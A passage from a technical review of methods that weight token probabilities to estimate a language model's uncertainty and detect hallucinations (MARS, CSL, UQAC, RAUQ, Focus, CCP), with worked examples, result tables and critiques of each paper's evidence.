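The paper is inconsistent about how a phrase's importance is divided among its tokens. The main text says it is split equally. The pseudocode instead divides the raw value by the number of tokens before applying the softmax, which would penalise long names. A six-token name with a raw value of 0.90 would enter the softmax at 0.15 per token, and a one-token phrase with a raw value of 0.20 would get 148 times the weight of each token in the name. The printed examples don't show which version Bakman and colleagues used. In one, "the tallest building" has the same importance as "in", which fits the main text. In another, "the capital city" has three times the importance of "is", which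 fits the pseudocode.

### Replacing the deletions with one small model

Run as described, the procedure needs one pass of Flair, plus one pass of BEM for every phrase. To avoid this, Bakman and colleagues trained a model with 110 million parameters to produce the phrases and their importances in a single pass. They started from BERT-base, removed its last layer and added two output layers. One marks each token as the beginning or the inside of a phrase, and the other gives the token's importance.

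The training set had 69,192 questions from TriviaQA and 87,925 from Natural Questions, another set of general-knowledge questions. Four language models with about 7 billion parameters each answered them, and Flair and BEM supplied the phrases and importances for the small model to imitate. Labelling the answers took about 200 GPU-hours on A100 graphics cards, and training took 7 GPU-hours.

Bakman and colleagues estimate that MARS adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They also calculate that MARS needs about 30 times less computation than TokenSAR for a ten-token answer, because TokenSAR runs a 355-million-parameter model once per token. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library of such methods, lists MARS as needing token probabilities but no extra samples or labelled answers. Users need no labels of their own,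 although BEM was trained on human ratings.

The small model inherits BEM's errors and may add its own. Bakman and colleagues report similar training and validation losses for it, but not how often it picks the phrase a person would call the answer. They suggest that human labels for importance might improve the model.

### Results on five models

Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on Llama-2-7b, its chat version, Mistral-7b, Falcon-7b and Llama-2-13b. The models answered 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 6,642 from a set the paper calls WebQA, all without a supporting passage. For WebQA, the paper cites a dataset of questions about images and text, but the questions appear to come from Web Questions. The paper's sample questions fit that set, and Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) use the name WebQA for it in *Do Not Design, Learn*.

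The table gives the AUROC (out of 100) averaged over the five models, first with equal weights and then with MARS. LN-PE and SE used five samples per question.

| Dataset | Confidence | LN-PE | SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.0 → 74.8 | 70.1 → 75.2 | 79.1 → 80.4 |
| Natural Questions | 67.3 → 69.6 | 66.4 → 69.1 | 72.0 → 72.6 |
| WebQA | 64.7 → 66.0 | 64.0 → 65.7 | 69.3 → 69.7 |

MARS improved all 45 combinations of model, dataset and method. Confidence gained 2.8 points on average and 5.8 at most, LN-PE gained 3.2 on average and 6.2 at most, and SE gained only 0.7 on average and 1.51 at most. Bakman and colleagues ran each experiment once, which they attribute to the computation required, and they give no confidence intervals. SE's smallest gain, 0.16, means little by itself. The improvement across all 45 combinations is better evidence, although the comparisons are not independent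 because they reuse the same questions and answers.

The benefit was largest on TriviaQA and smallest on WebQA, the only one of the three datasets that supplied no questions for training the importance model. The model's familiarity with the kind of question may not fully explain this pattern, because Natural Questions supplied more training questions than TriviaQA, but Confidence gained only 2.4 points there, about half as much as on TriviaQA.

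Bakman and colleagues say that Confidence with MARS can compete with plain SE while using less computation. In their results, however, plain SE scored higher than Confidence with MARS for every model on every dataset. On average, SE was 6.2 points above Confidence with equal weights, and MARS closed a little under half of that gap. MARS is a useful gain for little extra computation when only one answer can be generated per question, but SE remains the better score when there is enough computation to sample several.

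### Why the prompt favoured weighting

Every question came after the same two worked examples. The first paired a question about the capital city of Australia with the answer "The capital city of Australia is Canberra." The second paired a question about who painted "Starry Night" with a full sentence naming Vincent van Gogh. A model that follows this pattern restates the question and adds a name. Generation stopped at the first full stop, so each answer was a single sentence.

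Equal weighting does worst on this style of answer. If each word is one token, LNS gives "Canberra" one seventh of the weight in that sentence, while MARS can raise its share to 57%. If the prompt had led the models to reply with only a name, MARS would have been identical to LNS and produced no gain.

When an answer restates the question, LNS also depends on the length of the restatement. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and every other word a probability of 1. LNS is then 0.79 for "It is Canberra" and 0.91 for the seven-word sentence, although the model is equally uncertain about the capital in both. If MARS assigns all the importance to "Canberra", its scores are 0.63 and 0.67, which are much closer together. The unnormalised product of the token probabilities is 0.50 in both cases, so in this idealised example it completely removes the influence of the restated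 words without an importance model.

In practice, a model is not certain of every word in a restatement, so the product would also include noise from those words. Only experiments can show whether MARS beats the product, and the paper's experiments don't, because LNS is the only other scoring function they test. The paper also reports no AUROC for TokenSAR. Yaldiz and colleagues later compared MARS with TokenSAR on chat models, where MARS did not always beat even LNS.

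Bakman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark the answers instead of measuring word overlap, which was sensible because the answers were full sentences. They also varied the sampling temperature and the number of samples on TriviaQA with two of the models. MARS helped in every setting, and more so when there were fewer samples.

### How much the phrases contribute

To check whether phrases matter, Bakman and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test while deleting single tokens. For Llama-2-7b, Confidence scored 70.2 with equal weights, 72.5 with token-level importances and 75.1 with phrase-level ones. For Mistral-7b, the figures were 72.6, 75.3 and 78.0. So about half of Confidence's gain came from treating phrases as units. With SE, moving from tokens to phrases added only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

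They then varied how a phrase's importance is divided among its tokens. The table gives the TriviaQA results for Confidence and LN-PE.

| Who gets the phrase's importance | Confidence, Llama-2-7b | Confidence, Mistral-7b | LN-PE, Llama-2-7b | LN-PE, Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 75.1 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| The most uncertain token | 75.1 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| The least uncertain token | 69.9 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 72.8 |

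Giving all the weight to the least uncertain token removes nearly all the benefit, and Confidence falls slightly below its score with equal weights. Bakman and colleagues explain this with the example of "Shakespeare" split into "Shake" and "-speare". Once the model has written "Shake", "-speare" is almost certain, so its probability carries hardly any information about whether the model knows who wrote *Hamlet*.

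The same reasoning counts against the equal split that MARS uses. With an importance of 0.956 on the name, the earlier answer "It is Canberra" has a MARS score of 0.64 if the name is one token with probability 0.50, but 0.77 if it is split into "Can" at 0.50 and "berra" at 0.99. Giving all of the name's importance to "Can" would result in a score of 0.66, close to the one-token score. In the table, this rule is within 0.3 points of the equal split for Confidence and better by 1.2 and 0.7 points for LN-PE. Deleting whole phrases therefore corrects the estimate of what a name contributes, but splitting the name still affects the score through the token probabilities.

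### Medical questions

To test MARS outside general knowledge, Bakman and colleagues worked with medical professionals to pick 415 questions from MedMCQA that a model could answer without the multiple-choice options. Medicine-Chat, a version of Llama-2-7b-chat adapted to medicine, answered the questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

MARS raised Confidence from 62.41 to 62.89, LN-PE from 59.58 to 60.33 and SE from 62.89 to 64.48. With 415 questions, an AUROC near 62 has a standard error of at least 2.7 points. The error in the difference between two scores on the same questions is smaller, but the paper doesn't estimate it. The half-point rise for Confidence is weak evidence of any benefit.

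Bakman and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because medical answers need explanations several sentences long. Such answers contain more filler, so relevance weighting should have more to remove. They also contain several statements that matter, so a softmax that concentrates on one phrase suits them badly. The results cannot separate these effects because the model, subject and answer length all changed at once.

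### The Burj Khalifa comparison

Bakman and colleagues use an example to argue against TokenSAR. The question is "What is the tallest building in the world?", and the answer names the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, then adds that it soars into the sky and is "a marvel of modern engineering and architecture". The table gives the total of the printed weights for each of two phrases. The last column includes the uniform half, which the paper's figures omit, and assumes the 38 tokens listed there for TokenSAR.

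| Phrase | Equal weights | TokenSAR | MARS importance (u) | Final MARS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Burj Khalifa" | 15.8% | 15.5% | 84.3% | 50% |
| "modern engineering and architecture" | 10.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% | 6% |

TokenSAR gives the name slightly less weight than it would have if all tokens counted equally, and gives the closing compliment more. Most of its other weights are close to uniform. Deleting one of the six tokens in "The Burj Khalifa" leaves the name readable, so the similarity model's score changes little. MARS deletes the whole name, so the answer no longer identifies a building.

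The example shows that TokenSAR can miss the answer, but not how often it does. Bakman and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their own method's advantage, and its answer is unusually ornate.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) provide broader evidence in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that general similarity models overlook the decisive words. They rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed. Across 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose sentence encoder rated the contradictory answers as very similar, with a mean similarity of 0.91. Their test differs from TokenSAR, which deletes a token instead of swapping a fact and uses an encoder that reads both texts together instead of separately. The result supports the objection to general similarity but does not measure TokenSAR's error rate.

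Hoche and colleagues take the weights from an encoder trained to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones far from them. The encoder reads the question with one answer, and the size of the vector it gives each token serves as that token's importance. This method needs no deletions, and they report that it improves scores based on a single answer. Unlike MARS, it must be trained on answers that a judge model has marked right or wrong.

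### Words that express doubt

Yaldiz and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MARS, later criticised it with another sentence about the same building: "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight." The model may give high probabilities to both "might" and "Burj Khalifa". A person would still read "might" as a sign of doubt, but no choice of weights can capture that doubt because the formula uses only the word's probability, not its meaning.

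They regard phrase weights as a partial remedy, since a phrase groups neighbouring tokens but cannot represent how "might" changes the claim about the Burj Khalifa. They also argue that the fixed choice of a softmax may produce poor scores. A further objection is that MARS needs an answer-equivalence model, which may not exist for languages with little training data, and Bakman and colleagues tested MARS only in English.

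## CSL and related methods: weights from the model's own attention

TokenSAR and MARS each need a second model to estimate which tokens matter. The language model that wrote the answer already computes attention weights, which might provide the same information. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to draw on earlier text. At each position, the model gives a weight to every token up to that point and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads in total, and LLaMA2-13B has 1,600.

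*Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) introduces CSL, which turns the attention each answer token receives into a relevance weight. CSL is a direct alternative to TokenSAR and MARS. UQAC and RAUQ, both from 2025, use attention mainly to identify how tokens depend on one another.

### Asking the model to check its answer

CSL starts from a finished answer. It places the question and the answer in a new prompt that tells the model to decide whether the answer is correct, to focus on the answer and to reply Y or N. Four worked examples come first, including a correct answer with poor grammar that is marked Y. The prompt ends where the model would give its verdict, but CSL ignores the verdict. It takes the attention aᵢ from the last token of the prompt to the i-th answer token and divides it by the total over the answer:

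wᵢ = aᵢ / Σ aₙ

CSL(s) = Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

The probabilities pᵢ still come from the original generation. CSL uses the general weighted formula with weights that add up to 1, so it can replace LNS in any method that uses LNS.

Suppose the answer is "It is Sydney", and the attention from the last token of the prompt is 0.01 on "It", 0.01 on "is", 0.08 on "Sydney" and 0.90 on the rest of the prompt. Dividing by the answer's total of 0.10 gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With the token probabilities from the opening example, the score drops from 0.71 under equal weights to 0.47.

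The prompt is meant to make the weights depend on the question. To check this, Lin and colleagues paired one sentence about the 1969 Moon landing with three questions: when it happened, who took part and what they did. Attention to the relevant part of the sentence rose across the heads of Mistral-7B, with p-values of at most 9 × 10⁻⁹⁰. Those p-values treat the 1,024 heads as the sample, so they show that the shift is widespread within one model, but the test covers only one sentence.

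Lin and colleagues also tried CSL-Next, a variant without the extra prompt. It uses the attention from the step where the model predicts the next token after its finished answer. The idea is that the model may attend to the critical words of its answer even without a prompt to do so.

### Choosing the heads

Many attention heads handle grammar or other matters unrelated to the answer's content, so Lin and colleagues select a few. They calculate a CSL score from each head's attention, measure its AUROC on a validation set of 1,000 questions, and average the attention weights of the ten heads with the highest AUROCs. The ranking of heads was stable, with a rank correlation above 0.97 between validation and test AUROCs for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions.

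Selecting heads requires 1,000 answers already marked right or wrong, whereas TokenSAR and MARS need none from the user. Even the single best head beat LNS, and the gain peaked at around ten heads. When all the heads were averaged, which requires no labels, CSL still beat LNS, but CSL-Next did significantly worse than LNS. The prompt therefore contributes to CSL's gain over LNS, and CSL-Next depends on head selection.

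### Results on short answers

Lin and colleagues tested LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, repeating each test with ten randomly chosen validation sets. Two judge models marked the answers. Their combined marks agreed with human labels in 98.2% of cases on CoQA and TriviaQA and 91.8% on Natural Questions. The table gives the AUROC (out of 100) averaged over the three models.

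| Dataset | Product of probabilities | LNS | TokenSAR | CSL | CSL-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| CoQA | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| Natural Questions | 69.3 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

CSL beat the unnormalised product, LNS and TokenSAR in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its average gain over LNS was 2.3 points, compared with 0.4 for TokenSAR. These results are stronger evidence than the MARS experiments because they include a comparison with the unnormalised product.

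The comparison with TokenSAR is uneven because CSL used 1,000 labelled answers from the same dataset and none of the competing scores did. Lin and colleagues also describe TokenSAR as unaware of context, saying it compares two versions of the answer without the question. Duan and colleagues' original method includes the question with both versions, so the TokenSAR tested in these experiments may be weaker.

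The gains are surprising because the answers are so short. The prompts for TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain examples such as "House" and "Lorne Balfe", which lead the model to reply in a few words. Such answers have little filler to discount, yet the largest gain came on Natural Questions. One possible explanation is that the selected heads give more weight to the informative part of a name. In the MARS experiments, giving a phrase's weight to its most uncertain token worked as well as an equal split, or better, in most cases. Selecting heads by AUROC would favour any head whose attention had that effect, whether or not it tracked meaning. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

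CSL also improved semantic entropy (SE), adding 0.6 points over the length-normalised form on TriviaQA, 0.4 on CoQA and 2.2 on Natural Questions. These results used a sampling temperature of 0.5, which makes the samples less varied. At a temperature of 1.0, the gains were smaller, and length-normalised SE scored slightly higher than the CSL version for Gemma on CoQA.

Temperature also affected the comparison with Deg, a confidence score that measures how well an answer agrees with five further samples. On CoQA, Deg averaged 69.9 at a temperature of 0.5, below CSL. At 1.0 it reached 75.5, while CSL stayed at 72.8. As with MARS, better weights on a single answer do not always make up for the lack of further samples.

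### UQAC: tracing an answer back through its reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the uncertainty may lie far from the answer itself. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem for 200 tokens, writes "6 × 7 = 42" and then gives 42 as its answer. The final "42" has a probability close to 1 because it only repeats the line before. Any doubt was about whether 6 and 7 were the right numbers to multiply. A measure of confidence in the answer should allow for the other ways the reasoning could have gone:

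P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reasoning, question) · P(reasoning | question)

The sum runs over every possible reasoning text, so nobody can calculate it. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, approximate it by finding a few reasoning tokens on which the answer depends. Their method, UQAC, works backwards:

1. For each answer token, it takes the attention that the model used to generate that token and selects the 16 heads whose attention is most concentrated.
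2. It gives each earlier token the largest weight found in any of those heads, then adds up these weights over all the answer tokens.
3. It keeps up to three reasoning tokens with the highest totals, leaving out common function words. Once the chain has at least five tokens, a token also needs a total above 0.5.
4. It repeats the search from the tokens it has just kept, until it finds no new ones.

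The tokens collected in this way form the attention chain. UQAC then keeps at most ten of them, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's. One version of the score multiplies the probabilities of the answer tokens and the remaining chain tokens. In the general formula, this strict form of relevance weighting gives each token kept a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0. The weights do not add up to 1, and the score shrinks with every token kept, so the chain must stay short.

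The full method also models dependence between tokens. It replaces one chain token at a time with an alternative that had a probability above 0.01, recalculates the joint probability of the chain and the answer, and adds up the results. On average, the sum covers seven sequences, including the original. Because the other chain tokens stay fixed, the sum leaves out cases where a different early step would have changed everything after it.

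Li and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8k and MATH, and a set of mixed reasoning tasks, BBH. They report AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, they sort answers into 20 bins by score and average the gap between score and accuracy in each bin. A lower ECE is better. Each cell below gives AUROC and then ECE, both out of 100.

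| Score | GSM8k | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 60.7 / 48.4 | 73.9 / 43.7 | 66.1 / 38.1 |
| Probability of the whole response | 66.7 / 50.0 | 79.0 / 50.0 | 63.6 / 45.3 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 66.4 / 28.9 | 79.5 / 15.8 | 79.5 / 31.6 |
| UQAC, answer and filtered chain | 60.7 / 28.0 | 68.0 / 21.6 | 65.1 / 22.1 |
| UQAC, with alternatives | 61.3 / 33.6 | 69.5 / 25.8 | 66.7 / 24.2 |

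UQAC is no better overall than the probability of the answer tokens at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.6 points ahead on GSM8k and BBH but 4.4 points behind on MATH. The probability of the whole response does better on both mathematics sets. Li and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being longer in those sets.

UQAC's advantage is in calibration, but the test design makes it hard to interpret. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half the answers were correct. On such data, scoring every answer 0.5 would give an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 50. A lower ECE may therefore mean only that a method gives less extreme scores.

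To isolate attention's contribution, Li and colleagues applied the similarity filter to the whole response without first tracing a chain. Average AUROC for three small models fell by 1.0 points on GSM8k, 1.8 on MATH and 1.4 on BBH, but AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose on GSM8k and MATH.

### RAUQ: carrying doubt forward

Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification (RAUQ) works forwards through an answer and doesn't weight tokens by relevance. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example in which Llama-3.1 8B wrongly said that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait. One head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon" but was fairly high elsewhere in the answer. Most of the other tokens followed the question's wording, so we can't tell from this example alone whether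 the drop marks an error or just new content. Across more answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the selected head gave more attention to the preceding token in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Averaging over all heads largely hid this difference.

In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. This requires no labels. It then calculates a confidence for each token in turn:

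c₁ = p₁, and cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁ for later tokens

Here aᵢ is the selected head's attention from token i to the token before it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes the constant α as setting the trade-off between a token's own probability and the confidence carried forward. Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.2 for base models (those without instruction tuning). The layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln cᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest uncertainty among the middle layers.

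RAUQ can recover some of the uncertainty that relevance weighting misses. In the opening section's example, the model chose between "an elephant" and "a rhinoceros" when it wrote the article. Suppose "an" has a probability of 0.50, "elephant" then has 0.98, and the attention between them is 0.6. The confidence for "elephant" is 0.44, compared with 0.65 if "an" had a probability of 0.95. If the attention were 0.1 instead, that 0.65 would fall to 0.27 with both probabilities unchanged.

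These values are useful only for ranking, and they reintroduce some dependence on length. Even if every token has a probability of 1, the confidence falls from 1 at the first token towards 0.38 when the attention stays at 0.6. A three-token answer then has an uncertainty of 0.34 and a ten-token answer 0.74.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other methods on 12 datasets. They computed PRR over only the first half of the rejection curve, because few users would discard more than half the answers. The table averages results over the base models of Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Falcon-3, which have 7 to 10 billion parameters. SciQ is the set of science questions from the SAR experiments, and WMT19 is a German-to-English translation test.

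| Dataset | Product of probabilities | LNS | SAR | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.609 |
| CoQA | 0.291 | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.285 |
| SciQ | 0.493 | 0.255 | 0.395 | 0.490 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.073 | 0.246 | 0.181 | 0.178 |
| WMT19 | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| All twelve datasets | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.302 | 0.380 |

RAUQ has the best overall average of these four scores and leads clearly in translation. On TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ, it does no better than the plain product. On TruthfulQA, the source of the original observation, it trails LNS for three of the four models. Half of the 20 TruthfulQA answers that RAUQ rated most certain for Llama-3.1 8B were wrong, and most of these repeated common misconceptions.

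An ablation on Llama-3.1 8B tests the attention term and the carrying forward of confidence separately. LNS has an average PRR of 0.370. Adding only the attention term raises it to 0.388, adding only the carrying forward of confidence lowers it to 0.330, and the full formula, which uses both, reaches 0.413. Carrying confidence forward therefore helps only in combination with attention. The size of the gain is uncertain because Vazhentsev and colleagues also report averages of 0.388 and 0.395 for the full method on this model in other ablations. The difference comes mainly from one news summarisation dataset, where RAUQ scores 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in those ablations.

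For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues replace each token's probability with a confidence score based on the entropy at that position and set α to 0.9, which greatly reduces the role of attention. On Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, RAUQ averages 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean entropy alone.

### Does attention measure relevance?

Raw attention is a poor guide to meaning. Li and colleagues note that some models give disproportionately high attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the answer, so they first set that weight to zero. Their rule for choosing heads depends on this correction, because a head with nearly all its attention on the start marker would otherwise count as highly concentrated. CSL avoids the problem by normalising over the answer alone, which excludes the start marker because it is part of the prompt.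 However, the answer may receive only a small share of the attention, in which case CSL's weights are ratios between small numbers.

Models also attend more to recent tokens regardless of their meaning. UQAC cuts the attention to the most recent token to about a sixth of its value and reduces attention to the nine before it by less. RAUQ instead uses attention to the preceding token as its signal. Attention to nearby tokens can bias a search for relevant words but still be useful for modelling local dependence. CSL does not correct for this recency bias, which could distort CSL-Next in particular because it reads attention immediately after the answer's last token.

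Attention to a token can also draw on more than the token itself, because after the first layer each position holds information from earlier positions. A head that attends to a full stop, for example, may be drawing on the whole sentence before it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their selected heads sometimes emphasise tokens that a person would not consider important.

CSL selects attention heads whose weights give a high AUROC for predicting correctness, but weights could do that without following meaning. To address the concern that heads are selected by chance, Lin and colleagues compare CSL with CSL-Next, which uses a different prompt. The weights from the two methods are almost always positively correlated, usually close to 1, so chance is unlikely. But both methods select heads to predict correctness from the same token probabilities, so they could agree on weights that work for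 some reason other than relevance. Better evidence for relevance is that CSL also beat LNS with averages over all heads, which involve no selection by correctness.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen on CoQA work on other datasets. CSL still beat LNS for all three models, but its average gain was smaller than with heads chosen on the target dataset, falling from 1.9 to 0.9 points on TriviaQA and from 4.0 to 1.5 on Natural Questions. The results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. CSL-Next scored below LNS in three of the six model-dataset combinations. Some heads are therefore useful across question-answering datasets, but more than half of the gain depended on labels from the target dataset.

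RAUQ selects many of the same heads across more distant tasks. In 11 of the 13 middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, the head it chose most often was the same for translation and CoQA. RAUQ selects heads only by how much attention they give to the preceding token, so the overlap shows that the same heads attend strongly to that token in both tasks, not that they detect errors equally well in both. This makes the overlap weaker evidence than Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest for their claim that certain heads are especially sensitive to errors.

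Methods that learn more from attention transfer badly, because what they learn is largely specific to the task. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Lookback Lens, a classifier trained on the ratio of attention to the prompt and to the answer, and TAD, which learns from attention how tokens depend on one another. When the methods were trained on the target dataset, their average PRRs were 0.495 and 0.538, above RAUQ's 0.432. When they were trained on all the other datasets instead, their averages fell to 0.166 and 0.220.

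### Access to attention values

CSL, UQAC and RAUQ need attention values as well as token probabilities. A service that returns only text and token probabilities can support TokenSAR or MARS, but not these three. In practice, attention-based methods can be used only by people working with open models and by companies that run their own models.

For those with access, these methods need little extra computation. CSL runs the model once more to read its prompt, without generating text, and CSL-Next needs no extra pass. UQAC needs a few passes that can run in parallel. On one H100 graphics processor, RAUQ raised the average time per answer from 1.16 to 1.17 seconds, while SAR took 10.71 seconds because it needs further samples and a similarity model. For CSL, getting labelled answers takes more effort than the extra computation. Li and colleagues consider a validation set of 1,000 impractical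 in most real settings, and tasks other than question answering may also need a new prompt.

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that an open model could supply both the attention and the token probabilities for a closed one, but they do not test this. A substitute seems more plausible for CSL's weights than for RAUQ, because a different model could also identify which words answer the question. RAUQ uses attention to detect uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, and a second model may not have the same uncertainty.

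## Focus and CCP: keywords and claims in longer text

The methods so far give one score to a whole answer, but a paragraph can be right about most things and wrong about one. Suppose a biography contains 60 content words with a probability of 0.95 each and one false date with a probability of 0.10. Even if the function words get no weight, the geometric mean is 0.92, barely below the 0.95 it would be without the date. A user also can't tell from the score which detail to check.

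Longer text needs a score for each sentence, claim or name. Focus calculates these scores from keywords alone. Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) compares each word only with alternatives that would change what the text claims. Both give function words no weight, whereas TokenSAR usually gives them a little.

### Focus: keywords, earlier doubts and rare words

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, designed Focus to find hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Their test passages came from a version of GPT-3 that did not reveal its full probabilities, so they had a second, open model read the text and compute a probability for each token. They assume that a capable proxy model will give false statements low probabilities. Each token starts with the score

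hᵢ = −ln pᵢ + 2^Hᵢ

where pᵢ is the proxy's probability for the token and Hᵢ is the entropy at that position in bits. The paper calls the second term entropy, but it is really the effective number of alternatives. If the proxy divides its probability evenly among eight tokens, the surprisal is 2.1 and the second term is 8, so the number of alternatives can easily dominate.

A keyword filter then uses the language-processing library spaCy to keep only 18 kinds of named entity, such as people, places and dates, and all other nouns. The sentence score is the average over these keywords. Verbs, adjectives and negations get a weight of zero, so the sentence "It is not safe" has no keywords to average. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.focus*, from the uncertainty-methods library LM-Polygraph, returns an empty list of token scores in that case.

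Focus also passes doubt forward from one keyword to the next:

ĥᵢ = hᵢ + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ĥⱼ

The sum runs over earlier keywords. The weights wᵢⱼ come from the proxy's attention and add up to 1, and Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.9. In one biography, GPT-3 wrote that a politician was part of India's delegation to the United Nations in 1951, then repeated the claim with the year 1952. The repetition makes the second sentence highly probable, so its basic score is only 1.36, close to the minimum of 1. Adding the uncertainty from earlier keywords raises the score to 53.53.

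This step also raises scores when no keyword is especially doubtful. If every keyword has the same basic score and attends only to the keyword before it, the total score rises from one keyword to the next, towards ten times the basic score, so later keywords look more suspicious only because of their position.

Two further corrections deal with true words that have low probabilities. After "Caquatto was born in", the proxy could continue with a town or a year, so even the right year may have a low probability. Focus inserts a label such as "date" before each named entity, which makes the proxy give words of that type higher probabilities, and drops candidates with a probability below 0.01. It then multiplies each candidate's probability by its inverse document frequency, which is higher for words found in few documents, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a rare word has a probability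 of 0.2 and an inverse document frequency of 8, and a common word has 0.8 and 2, both end up at 0.5. This last correction raises the probability of false rare names as much as true ones.

### How much the keyword filter contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on 1,908 sentences from 238 GPT-3 biographies that people had checked for accuracy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and the correlation between passage scores and human judgements. Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, and recall is the share of false items that the method flags. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of false items, so its baseline, unlike AUROC's, varies between datasets.

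The table shows the effect of adding each step in turn, with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the proxy. All values are out of 100. The middle column treats accurate sentences as the class to find.

| Score | AUPRC, false sentences | AUPRC, accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 |
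| With doubt passed forward | 86.7 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| With entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| With word rarity | 89.8 | 65.7 | 77.2 |

The full method beat the best version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares a text with further samples and scored 87.3, 61.8 and 69.1. The keyword filter supplied only a small part of the gain, adding 0.9 points for false sentences and 5.0 points of correlation, while entity types added 17.7 points of correlation. For false sentences, though, using keywords alone beat averaging over all tokens with all 22 proxy models that Zhang and colleagues tried, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

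A keyword filter misses errors in other kinds of words. On FRANK, a set of model-written news summaries, Zhang and colleagues found that scoring all tokens worked better than scoring only keywords. They attributed this to errors in verbs, pronouns and prepositions, and dropped the filter for that dataset.

### CCP: separating the claim from its wording

Entity types help because they remove doubt about what kind of fact comes next. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, built CCP on a broader version of this idea. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in the choice of a word:

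- **Claim type:** which claim to make next, such as a person's year of graduation or field of study.
- **Surface form:** how to word the claim, such as "art" or "painting".
- **Claim:** what to assert, such as "painting" or "sculpture" as the field of study.

Only uncertainty about the claim itself suggests a factual error. To isolate it, CCP takes the ten most probable words at each position and substitutes each of them for the word that the model wrote. An entailment model like the one in SE then compares each new version with the original. If the new version entails the original, CCP treats the two words as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative makes a rival claim of the same type. If the relation is neutral, the alternative belongs to a different type of claim, and CCP ignores it. The score for the word is

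CCP = (probability of entailing words) / (probability of entailing and contradicting words)

Suppose a model writes that a physicist "was born in Warsaw in 1868", when she was born there in 1867. The probabilities after "She was born in" might be as follows.

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to "She was born in Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.40 | Entails |
| Warszawa | 0.05 | Entails |
| Kraków | 0.10 | Contradicts |
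| Paris | 0.05 | Contradicts |
| 1867 | 0.25 | Neutral |
| November | 0.10 | Neutral |

The CCP of "Warsaw" is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, although its probability is only 0.40. Most of the model's uncertainty was about whether to give the place or the date first. If the model then gives 0.45 to "1868", 0.40 to "1867" and 0.10 to "1866" for the year, the CCP of "1868" is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, because the three years contradict one another.

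CCP scores a claim by multiplying the values for its words and subtracting the product from 1. Function words, which Fadeeva and colleagues identify with a stop-word list from the NLTK software library, always count as 1. Suppose "born" has a CCP of 0.98, and the model gives "She", "was" and "born" probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80. It gives "in" a probability of 0.90 before the place and 0.95 before the year.

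| Claim | Product of probabilities | Product of CCPs | CCP uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw (right) | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| She was born in 1868 (wrong) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
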